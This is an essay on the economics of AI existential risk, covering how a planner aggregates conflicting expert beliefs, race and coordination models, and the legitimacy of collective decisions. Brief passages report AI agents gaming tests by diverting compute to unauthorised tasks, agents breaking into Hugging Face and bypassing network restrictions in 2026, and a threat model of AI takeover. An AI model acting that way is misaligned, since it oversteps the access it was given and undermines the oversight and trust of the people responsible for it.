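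Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) showed that the conflict is general. If people differ enough in both beliefs and utilities, a planner can't average the beliefs, add up the utilities and still respect every unanimous preference. In Mongin's setting, a planner who maximises expected utility and always respects unanimity generally has to adopt one person's preferences. This makes that person a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem, even when the planner can compare different people's welfare.

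A planner that adds up what the groups themselves expect, 0.49 and 0.25, and approves on that basis will also see gains where there are none. Suppose A promises to pay B 10 units of welfare if AI proves dangerous but people survive to settle up, and B promises to pay A 1 unit if it proves safe. By their own probabilities, A expects to gain 0.89 and B 1.75. The planner counts a benefit of 2.64, although the bet only moves welfare from one group to the other.

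### Should the planner respect such agreement?

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that this kind of unanimity has little authority. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. They agree only because they want opposite results and hold contradictory beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't claim that it should not take place.

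They propose that society should defer to unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that a planner meets this condition if and only if the planner's beliefs are a weighted sum of people's beliefs and the planner's utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it doesn't by itself rule out giving all the weight to one person. The planner must also follow any agreement between people with identical stakes, as long as the weights on beliefs aren't negative. For example, if both groups stood to gain 1 or lose 2, they would approve of AI whether the chance of loss was 1 per cent, 25 per cent or any average of the two, so the planner would approve too.

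The decision analyst Howard Raiffa had reached a similar view in 1968. He noticed that a panel of experts could unanimously prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favoured another, and he thought the panel should follow the averages.

The AI case is less clear-cut than the duel. The duel's total is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so a utilitarian can reject it without knowing who is likely to win. AI has a positive total whenever the risk is below 3.7 per cent, so the planner can't dismiss the groups' agreement as a mistake without taking a position on how dangerous AI is.

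Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest counting unanimity only if a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails this test because no single probability of the first man winning would make both men want to fight. Both groups would approve the agreement about AI at 1 per cent, so it passes. But the belief that justifies the agreement may be false. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* instead limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. If that means everyone must still approve under every reasonable belief, the agreement about AI fails once society accepts 25 per cent as reasonable, because A would not approve at that probability.

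A defender of the groups can call the planner's rejection paternalistic, because it denies two groups of adults something they both want on the basis of a probability that neither believes. But A's approval depends on a claim about the world that B thinks is badly wrong. If B convinced A, A would oppose the project, whereas if A convinced B, both would still support it, B more strongly than before. What the planner should do therefore depends mainly on who is right about the risk, and the groups' unanimity is little evidence about that. Wide disagreement in beliefs can even make a shared conclusion less credible. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), experts value an option identically but hold such different beliefs that a decision-maker stops trusting their consensus and chooses something safe.

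People can also share a probability for bad reasons. Suppose that after a race between three horses, one gambler learns only that horse 1 lost and another learns only that horse 2 lost. Both now give horse 3 a 50 per cent chance and are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. If they pooled what they know, they would see that horse 3 has won. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* calls this problem complementary ignorance. Even the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues would make the planner indifferent between the two bets. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their private information. Two AI companies that keep their safety test results secret from each other could be in the gamblers' position, and publishing the results would help more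 than averaging the companies' estimates.

### How far apart the estimates are

Actual estimates of the danger range far more widely than from 1 to 25 per cent. Growiec and Prettner collect individual estimates ranging from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to more than 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). These are public statements by people known for their views, so they show how wide the disagreement is but not what a typical expert thinks.

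Group estimates are lower than the alarming individual ones, but they answer different questions:

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | median 5% |
| The same survey | Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | median 10% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | median 0.38% |
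| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Will humanity go extinct, or almost, by 2100? | mean 5%, of which AI contributes about 3 points |

In the survey of researchers, losing control is one way AI could cause the disaster, so it should not be rated more likely than the disaster in general. Its higher median shows how sensitive such answers are to wording, although different respondents answered the two questions. The answers also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is also three years old, a long time in this field. The Metaculus figure is recent, but Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that forecasters there have no reason to predict extinction, because they would not be alive to receive the points.

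Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found two camps, one that views AI as a controllable tool and one that views it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. That doesn't prove them wrong, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

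Even identical estimates can conceal disagreement. Growiec and Prettner break the probability of doom into four parts: the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned AI later goes wrong and can't be corrected (p₄). Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who sets all four probabilities at 50 per cent gets an overall risk of 19 per cent. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive but gives it only a 30 per cent chance of taking over, with p₃ at 30 per cent and p₄ at 50 per cent, gets about the same figure. But a planner deciding whether to develop AI needs to know the risk if it is developed. The first person's figure then rises to 38 per cent, because it had included a 50 per cent chance that AI would not arrive, while the second person's stays at about 20 per cent. A planner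 who averages people's overall figures without checking what they assume will therefore underestimate the risk of developing AI.

The method of averaging matters too. The ordinary average of 1 and 25 per cent is 13 per cent, but averaging the odds geometrically gives 5.5 per cent. The planner in the example would still reject AI, by a margin of 0.96 instead of 5.02. A planner who gave A's estimate about nine-tenths of the weight in an ordinary average would accept AI.

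### When all the beliefs may be wrong

Economists have usually assumed that the planner knows enough to work out the best policy, as *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* observes. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, drops that assumption and uses disagreement among AI experts as his opening example. His planner worries that everyone's beliefs are misspecified, meaning that reality may not match any of them. It values a policy at

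min over p of { E_p[u] + λ · (distance from p to the nearest belief in Q) }.

Q is the set of beliefs the planner takes seriously, and u is social utility. The planner imagines an opponent who picks the true probability p to make the policy turn out badly, but who is penalized for moving p away from Q. A higher λ increases this penalty, so a high λ represents a planner who trusts the beliefs in Q. The distance between p and Q is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

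In the example of groups A and B, suppose Q contains only A's estimate of 1 per cent. With λ = 50, the opponent raises the risk to 2.9 per cent, AI is worth 1.04 after the penalty, and the planner approves it. With λ = 20, the opponent raises the risk to 13 per cent, AI is worth −0.60, and the planner rejects it. So a planner who starts from the most reassuring estimate can still reject AI because that estimate may be wrong.

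In Mudekereza's model, the planner can put any individual beliefs, and any blends of them, into Q. It chooses the set that makes the best available policy look most valuable. His main result is a proof that this set always contains only one individual's belief and never a blend. In the example with λ = 50, the planner adopts A's 1 per cent because AI is then worth 1.04, whereas with B's 25 per cent it would decline AI and get 0.

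The selection rule is hard to defend as caution. Preferring an estimate because it implies more welfare is wishful thinking, and a planner worried about extinction should ask who has the better evidence. Mudekereza also defends the refusal to blend estimates on the ground that a mixture of two models is a "statistical artifact" with less content than either. If AI is either a tool with a 1 per cent risk or an agent with a 25 per cent risk, neither theory predicts 13 per cent. But a planner who finds the two theories equally likely still has to act, and 13 per cent is the right number to act on.

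Mudekereza shows that even when the planner must take every belief and every blend into account, the blends make no difference to the value of any policy. In the example, the planner now uses B's 25 per cent and rejects AI. The choice between the two procedures therefore determines whether the planner uses the most optimistic or the most pessimistic group's probability.

Blending becomes possible if people hold ranges of beliefs that overlap. Suppose A considers anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible and B anything from 8 to 25 per cent. Under Mudekereza's alternative condition, the planner must follow a unanimous preference only if it holds across each person's whole range, and it can use only beliefs that everyone whose utility it counts finds plausible, here 8 to 10 per cent. The planner then rejects AI without overruling anyone, because A expects −4.1 at 10 per cent and so no longer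 clearly approves.

If the ranges don't overlap, the planner can respect only one group's preferences. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds the same problem for a broader class of preferences, even when people's views differ only slightly. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead requires the planner to consider every combination of individual beliefs. With equal weights and the ranges above, these combinations give every risk from 4.5 to 17.5 per cent. The planner rejects AI at all of these risks, so in this case it doesn't need to settle who is right.

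Mudekereza's February 2026 revision, retitled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, states the impossibility more cautiously, as holding "under several desiderata". The penalty for possible error is more useful for AI policy than the theorem about dictators, because it gives the planner a reason to be careful even if the experts agree.

### The people who actually decide

Growiec and Prettner doubt that anyone will aggregate preferences. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and they suspect that these people have "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". The social ranking would then be dictatorial in Arrow's sense, and humanity would behave as if it were much less cautious than its average member.

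Their evidence is thin. They infer the leaders' attitudes from public appearances and life trajectories, and note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews while continuing to develop AI. They grant that competition may also make leaders feel forced to go ahead.

Jones's model gives their suspicion some support. With γ = 2, someone who consumes a hundred times as much as the average American has a flow utility of 6.99, and the upper limit is 7. If that person cared only about their own consumption, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 0.14 per cent. A very rich person who knowingly accepts a 10 per cent risk must either have unusual preferences or want something other than consumption.

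A longer life is one possibility. If AI also halved this person's yearly risk of dying from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the limit would rise to about 17 per cent at a pure time preference of 2 per cent, which is within the range the leaders mention. So a leader with ordinary risk aversion and high hopes for medicine could make the same choice as a reckless one, and we couldn't tell from the choice alone which kind of leader made it.

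Research on entrepreneurs doesn't settle the matter either. A 2001 meta-analysis by Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth found that entrepreneurs were more willing to take risks than managers. In 2004, John Miner and Nambury Raju added 14 studies that suggested entrepreneurs were more cautious, and concluded that the question remained unresolved. Both analyses are about ordinary business risks, and someone willing to risk a company might not be willing to risk everyone's life.

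Growiec and Prettner suggest that their calculations with a curvature of 1 or below partly capture a world in which such leaders decide. In their baseline, lowering the curvature from 1.5 to 1 raises the accepted risk from 0.28 per cent to 45 per cent. But the higher figure would then be a prediction of what the leaders will accept, and it wouldn't show that a planner who gives everyone's preferences equal weight should accept it too.

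## What does the planner's answer mean when rivals decide separately?

The leaders of individual companies and countries make separate decisions about AI, so one who refuses a gamble may only let someone else take it. They can end up running a risk that every one of them would have voted against. The planner never faces this problem, because if it declines AI, nobody builds AI.

### Cutting corners to win

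*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first transformative AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the case of two teams that know each other's capabilities, each team chooses a safety level s, and the team with the higher value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the other team is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

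Suppose one team leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The other can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore can't choose more safety than Δ/e without losing the race. If the lead Δ is 0.2 and the enmity e is 0.5, the AI is safe with a probability of 40 per cent. Full safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the other team's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both would sign a binding agreement to guarantee it. Without an agreement, if the leader chose full safety, the trailing team would cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win.

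*Racing to the precipice* finds that the race becomes more dangerous when teams are more hostile to each other, and that adding teams can also raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about one's rivals. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified this result, finding that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, while those who discover they are close take fewer precautions. In the example, a lead of 0.4 allows 80 per cent safety and a lead of 0.05 only 10 per cent.

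### When everyone wants the same thing

Joint decisions can matter even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who care only about the common good and can each act alone in a way that affects everybody. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group. This happens because people who underestimate the harm are the most likely to act, as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* says in its summary of the argument. In an example from *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), four of five people think a technology is too dangerous to release, and the fifth releases it.

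Five developers could all use Jones's calculation and his 4.9 per cent risk cutoff (γ = 2, faster growth only), and one of them could still launch an AI that the planner would reject. If they estimate the risk at 3, 8, 10, 12 and 20 per cent, a planner using the average of 10.6 per cent would reject the AI, but the developer who estimates 3 per cent would launch it.

Thoughtful developers would partly correct for this. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* borrows an argument from Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's work on juries. My launch makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, and their holding back is evidence of danger. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe (worth 1) or dangerous (worth −1), and each of five developers has a private test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time:

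| How the developers decide | Chance of launch if dangerous | Chance of launch if safe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusts its own test | 67% | almost 100% | 0.16 |
| Each also considers why the others held back | 37% | 89% | 0.26 |
| They take a majority vote | 6% | 94% | 0.44 |

Careful reasoning helps, but a vote helps much more. A vote works only if the losing side obeys it, which again assumes that society can decide collectively.

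Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people hold back from acting alone when the group would disagree. They also concede, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, that history doesn't support the principle. Deferring to the group would have silenced many dissidents who were right. The concession matters less when the risk is extinction, because nobody could learn from that mistake afterwards.

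### A race that ignores the size of the disaster

One might expect rivals to slow down if the disaster is bad enough. The finance scholar David Tan denies this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals can deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs the leader I and goes safely with probability π, and otherwise each rival loses D. If S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second, the expected payoffs are:

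Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. In a winner-takes-all race (S = 0), it deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. The planner still waits until V exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. The table extends the earlier example, with π = 0.9 and I = 1, to a larger disaster:

| Lowest prize at which deployment happens | D = 10 | D = 100 |
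|---|---|---|
| A rival wants to avoid coming second | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A rival insists on an expected gain for itself | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| The planner decides | 3.3 | 23.3 |

Suppose the prize is 1.5 and D is 10. Leading is worth 1.35 − 1 − 1 = −0.65 and following is worth −1. Each rival would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth zero. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

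Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that the leader must post in advance and forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 20 in the example, raises the leader's threshold to the planner's. In his formula, though, the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, while in his text it forfeits the deposit whatever happens next. If the leader is certain to lose the deposit by deploying without a certificate, 2(1 − π)D is enough, which is 2 instead of 20. Even so, no company could cover the cost of global ruin, and Tan thinks the idea works best for disasters that people survive.

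The other remedy is to share the prize. Here the follower's share must be at least

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is a third when D is 10 and 48 per cent when D is 100. At an equal split nobody wants to go first, because the leader pays the cost of deployment and gains nothing extra for it. That could delay even a safe AI, which Tan considers an acceptable price for a margin of error.

Each remedy needs an authority that both rivals obey. That authority has to collect the deposit from both, or make the winner share after it has become the most powerful actor in the world.

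### Does the danger really cancel?

The size of the disaster cancels out only if holding back does nothing to reduce the risk. This means that if I wait, my rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. If either the timing or the chance would differ, the size of the disaster matters again.

In the first case, my rival might also hold back if I do. With a prize of 1.5, leading is worth 0.35 more to me than following, while preventing deployment saves me an expected loss of 1 when D is 10. I should therefore wait if my restraint has more than a 35 per cent chance of preventing deployment. The required chance falls as the disaster gets worse, to 3.5 per cent when D is 100.

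Now suppose my rival is certain to deploy, but takes longer to do so. In Tan's formula for safety, π = 1 − e^(−λτ), the risk falls as research time τ increases. If the extra time raises π from 0.9 to 0.95, my expected loss from following falls from 1 to 0.5, and following becomes better than leading. With D at 100, raising π by just over a third of a percentage point would be enough.

The cancellation may therefore apply to the last days of a very close race, but not to years of competition in which rivals watch and respond to each other. Tan makes the same point when he distinguishes his model from those in which rivals can still choose whether to race.

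The danger can also lead a rival to deploy. Suppose I think my AI is 90 per cent safe and yours only 80 per cent. When D is 10, my expected loss is 2 if I follow and 1 if I deploy my own. I would then deploy an AI worth nothing to keep you from deploying yours. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". You may also believe that your AI is the safer one, in which case at least one of us is wrong.

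### Restraint that rivals can sustain

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side ranks the outcomes from best to worst as racing alone, nobody racing, everybody racing, and holding back alone. With that ranking, each side should race whatever the other does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that a large enough shared danger changes the order of the payoffs. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first. Otherwise the chances are even. If either accelerates, both lose c. Compared with neither accelerating, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 −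 x)(A − B) and loses c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. The payoffs to a country are:

| This country / its rival | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal / normal | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated / normal | 7 | 4 |
| Normal / accelerated | 3 | 0 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 5 | 2 |

At a cost of 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. At a cost of 4, it does best to match its rival, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Which one they get depends on trust. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 2/c, where c is the cost. This threshold is 50 per cent at a cost of 4 and 10 per cent at a cost of 20.

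The same logic undid the cancellation in Tan's model. Tan in effect assumes that restraint has no chance of preventing a disaster, while Abraham and colleagues allow a positive chance. Their model also has a weakness, because it assumes that the extra risk disappears entirely if both countries develop AI at the normal pace. They stress that restraint needs verification, because a country that suspects its rival of accelerating will accelerate as well.

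Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, presents a less hopeful model of the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can continuously adjust how fast they advance their capability. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable company's capability is ahead of safety. Pacing means keeping capability level with safety. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

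Some illustrative numbers show what their main theorem implies. Let a company that races gain one unit of capability a year, while safety advances by half a unit. Each unit raises the company's own profits by 50 per cent and lowers its rival's by 30 per cent (in continuously compounded terms). If both race, their profits grow at 20 per cent a year, and if both pace, at 10 per cent. With a constant yearly risk of disaster while they are ahead of safety:

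- Below 10 per cent, joint pacing can't last, because the extra growth is worth the risk.
- Between 10 and 25 per cent, both pacing and racing can sustain themselves.
- Above 25 per cent, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Contrary to Tan, a higher danger does restrain selfish companies, but it has to be very high. In Jones's simpler model, the planner refuses AI at a yearly risk of 1.7 per cent, whereas these companies would race at 9 per cent. One reason for the difference is that a company counts only its own lost profits, though the two models also differ in other ways. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

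Secrecy weakens restraint, because a company that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 per cent, companies facing a yearly risk of 12 per cent can sustain pacing only if they discover a rival's new capabilities within about eight months. If the yearly risk is 15 per cent, the limit is about 22 months.

### Why the planner's cutoff can mislead one developer

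Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, puts the race from *Racing to the precipice* into Jones's simpler model. The team that uses more AI wins, after counting any head start, and the loser gets only part of the winner's consumption. In Jones's example with log utility and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the planner stops after 40 years. In a race where the loser gets 70 per cent of the winner's consumption and the leader has a head start worth 1.8 years, the leader has to continue for 139 years to discourage the other team:

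| | No AI | Planner | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of AI use | 0 | 40 | 139 |
| Chance of survival | 100% | 67% | 25% |
| Expected flow utility | 6 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

(The draft gives the survival chances as 0.67% and 0.25%, but its formula produces the ones used here.) The planner concludes that AI is worth having, but if AI means this race, people would be better off without it. A head start of 3.6 years restores the planner's result. By Currie's formula, the race is worse than no AI if the head start is below about 2.3 years.

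The race ends only because both teams become so rich that the trailing one no longer thinks winning is worth the extra danger. Currie doubts that a real race would end this way. The model's results do fit Abraham and colleagues' claim that danger can restrain rivals. If the risk per year of use doubles to 2 per cent, the leader stops after 41 years and the chance of survival rises from 25 to 44 per cent. People are still worse off overall because they end up much less rich.

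The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained in 1956 why advice from an ideal case can fail in this way. Their theory of second best holds that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may not improve the outcome. Jones's cutoff is right for someone who controls every developer. A single developer can obey it but can't make the others do so, and obeying it alone may not help.

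Take the case behind Jones's 4.9 per cent cutoff, where the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. A careful developer has an AI with an 8 per cent risk, and a careless one has an AI with a 12 per cent risk. The planner would forbid both. What the careful developer should do alone depends on what its launch does to the other:

| Outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 325 |
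| Only the careful developer launches | 314 |
| Only the careless developer launches | 301 |
| Both launch, with separate risks | 277 |

If launching first would stop the careless developer, the careful one should break the planner's rule and launch, unless holding back has more than a 56 per cent chance of getting the careless one to hold back too. If launching first wouldn't stop the careless developer, the careful one should hold back even though the other will certainly launch, because a second dangerous AI only adds to the risk.

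A developer can easily misuse this argument, because it has a strong incentive to believe that it is the careful one and that its launch will keep others out. The planner's cutoff and the developer's opinion of itself are then both poor guides to what that developer should do.

Markets can produce a similar problem without any prize for being first. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* considers firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a test. This diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, but each firm takes that risk as given. Prices limit the diversion somewhat. When agents do less useful work, wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and worth more to the agents. The shared risk weakens this effect because it threatens profits but not the agents' test scores.

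With a single sector, the planner may want less AI capacity. In an example with two sectors, software and devices, more AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then do more useful work, total diversion falls and people are better off. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to one sector and lowers it when applied to the other. A regulator who could regulate only one sector and knew only that the whole economy had too much AI might easily make things worse.

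### What companies and governments did in 2026

The models differ on whether rivals can restrain themselves. There is some evidence from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

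This company policy applies second-best reasoning, and it is defensible for one developer acting alone. But the pledge now lapses in a close race, where *Racing to the precipice* predicts the least safety. If every developer followed the same rule, none would pause when they were tied. A promise to pause if the others also paused would be more useful, because it would give rivals a reason to expect that their own restraint might work.

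Companies did pause later in the year. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

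These pauses are evidence against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster won't slow the race, but they don't refute it, because attacking another company also brings lawsuits and investigations, which work like the private liability he recommends. Each company also chose when to stop and when to resume. Within a week of OpenAI's September pause, Google announced a new frontier model (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). The pauses show that a developer can stop itself for a while, but not that its pause makes the others stop.

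AI company leaders also said they wanted to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for pacing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

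The letter asked for tools to make joint restraint possible, so its signatories evidently thought these were still missing. Amodei proposed outside evaluators embedded in companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they could shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed, provided they tell its rivals what they find. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

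On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord shows that the main American developers can agree on a common text within weeks. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of the three measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

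Four days earlier, the US government had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel can prevent misunderstandings, and it gives rivals a place to start building trust. But it doesn't commit either country to a limit or let either inspect the other's laboratories.

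Jones's models have a single decision-maker who can make all the developers stop. By early October 2026, nobody had that power, although companies could restrain themselves briefly and governments could talk.

### The ban on biological weapons

Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a sign that adversaries can agree to hold back. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The convention followed in 1972 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, which most countries have never built.

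This restraint was unusually easy because the United States already had nuclear weapons and its government thought that biological ones would add little. In the terms of the RAND model, A was barely larger than B. Many people in government and industry believe that advanced AI, by contrast, would add a great deal.

The convention also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Other countries kept to the ban for two decades while one of its main parties cheated on a huge scale. They could do so without disaster because the secret programme never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. If the first advanced AI would be as valuable as people think, a rival that cheated for even two years might leave the others no time to respond.

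## Would a government be entitled to act on the planner's answer?

A body that could stop every AI developer or let them all go ahead would have the power that Jones gives his planner. Even if it had worked out the planner's risk cutoff correctly, it would still need a right to use that power over eight billion people, many of whom would reject the reasoning behind its decision.

### Advice for a benevolent despot

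The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell faced a version of this problem in an 1896 treatise on just taxation. Taxation is coercion, and Wicksell did not assume that the state was entitled to it. As Filoso (2026) puts it in *The Impossible Unanimity*, legitimacy has to come from rules that free individuals could accept. The American economist James Buchanan came across the treatise in 1948 and built much of his career on it. Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes Buchanan's summary of its message, which was that economists should stop giving advice "as if they were employed by a benevolent despot".

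Sugden argues in *What should economists do now?* that economists implicitly assume a despot when they address their recommendations to "the policy-maker" or "the government". The recommendations are meant to maximise social welfare, so economists are assuming that whoever receives them wants to maximise it and can. Jones's planner fits that description exactly, whereas real ministers also want to win elections and please their donors.

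Buchanan objected more fundamentally that a society isn't the kind of thing that makes choices. In 1954 he asked why Arrow expected a group to rank its options as consistently as one person would. On his view, the circular majorities over building, pausing and banning AI merely reflect three groups of people who want different things, so there is no defect for a planner to repair. In his Nobel *Banquet speech* (Buchanan, 1986), he credited Wicksell with noticing that economists contradict themselves when they treat individuals as the source of all value but judge the economy by a standard that isn't any individual's.

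Buchanan often compared politics to poker, in which the players first agree on the rules and then play within them. He wanted economists to advise on the rules. *The behavioural economist and the social planner* (Sugden, 2013) contrasts advice to a planner with advice to individuals who are looking for agreements that benefit them all. In the second kind of advice, "better for society" means that everyone in the society agrees it is better.

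Wicksell's own rule was unanimity in a parliament that mirrors the population, with each item of spending tied to the taxes that pay for it. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that the rule is attractive because everyone gets benefits worth at least what they pay. Tying spending to taxes matters for AI too. In the earlier example with four owners among ten people, a vote on launching the AI fails by six to four, but a vote on launching it and sharing the gains equally could pass unanimously.

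That assumes all ten accept the example's 5 per cent extinction risk. Anyone who puts the risk above 11.5 per cent would do better without the AI, even with equal sharing, and under unanimity one such person can stop it. Wicksell later settled for a majority of three-quarters or seven-eighths (encyclopedia entry, *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*). Eight of the ten could then overrule the other two under the first rule, but the second would require nine. Buchanan and his co-author Gordon Tullock also found strict unanimity unworkable and looked for a "workable unanimity" (Econlib, *James M. Buchanan*).

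None of these thresholds determines what happens when a vote falls short. Wicksell was thinking of new taxes, so a failed vote meant no tax. With AI, a seven-eighths threshold would let a small minority block it if it is illegal until approved, or impose it on everybody if it is legal until banned. Buchanan hoped that people would agree on such rules before they knew which side they would be on, but it is late for that with AI, because its owners already know which side they are on.

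### Government House

The philosopher Bernard Williams worried about utilitarians who actually hold power. He called their position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, an elite decides by adding up welfare, while the people it rules follow simpler rules and don't know how it decides. Williams's main target was Sidgwick, who thought that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

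Suppose a government could launch Jones's AI, which would raise growth to 10 per cent and halve mortality. At γ = 2, a total utilitarian would accept a risk of extinction of up to 29 per cent, while a planner who counts only people alive today would accept at most 21.6 per cent. If the actual risk were 25 per cent, a total utilitarian government would launch the AI partly for the sake of extra people who wouldn't otherwise exist. It might find it more convenient to tell voters that the launch was meant to cure their diseases. That reason wouldn't justify the risk, and voters who believed it couldn't object to the real one.

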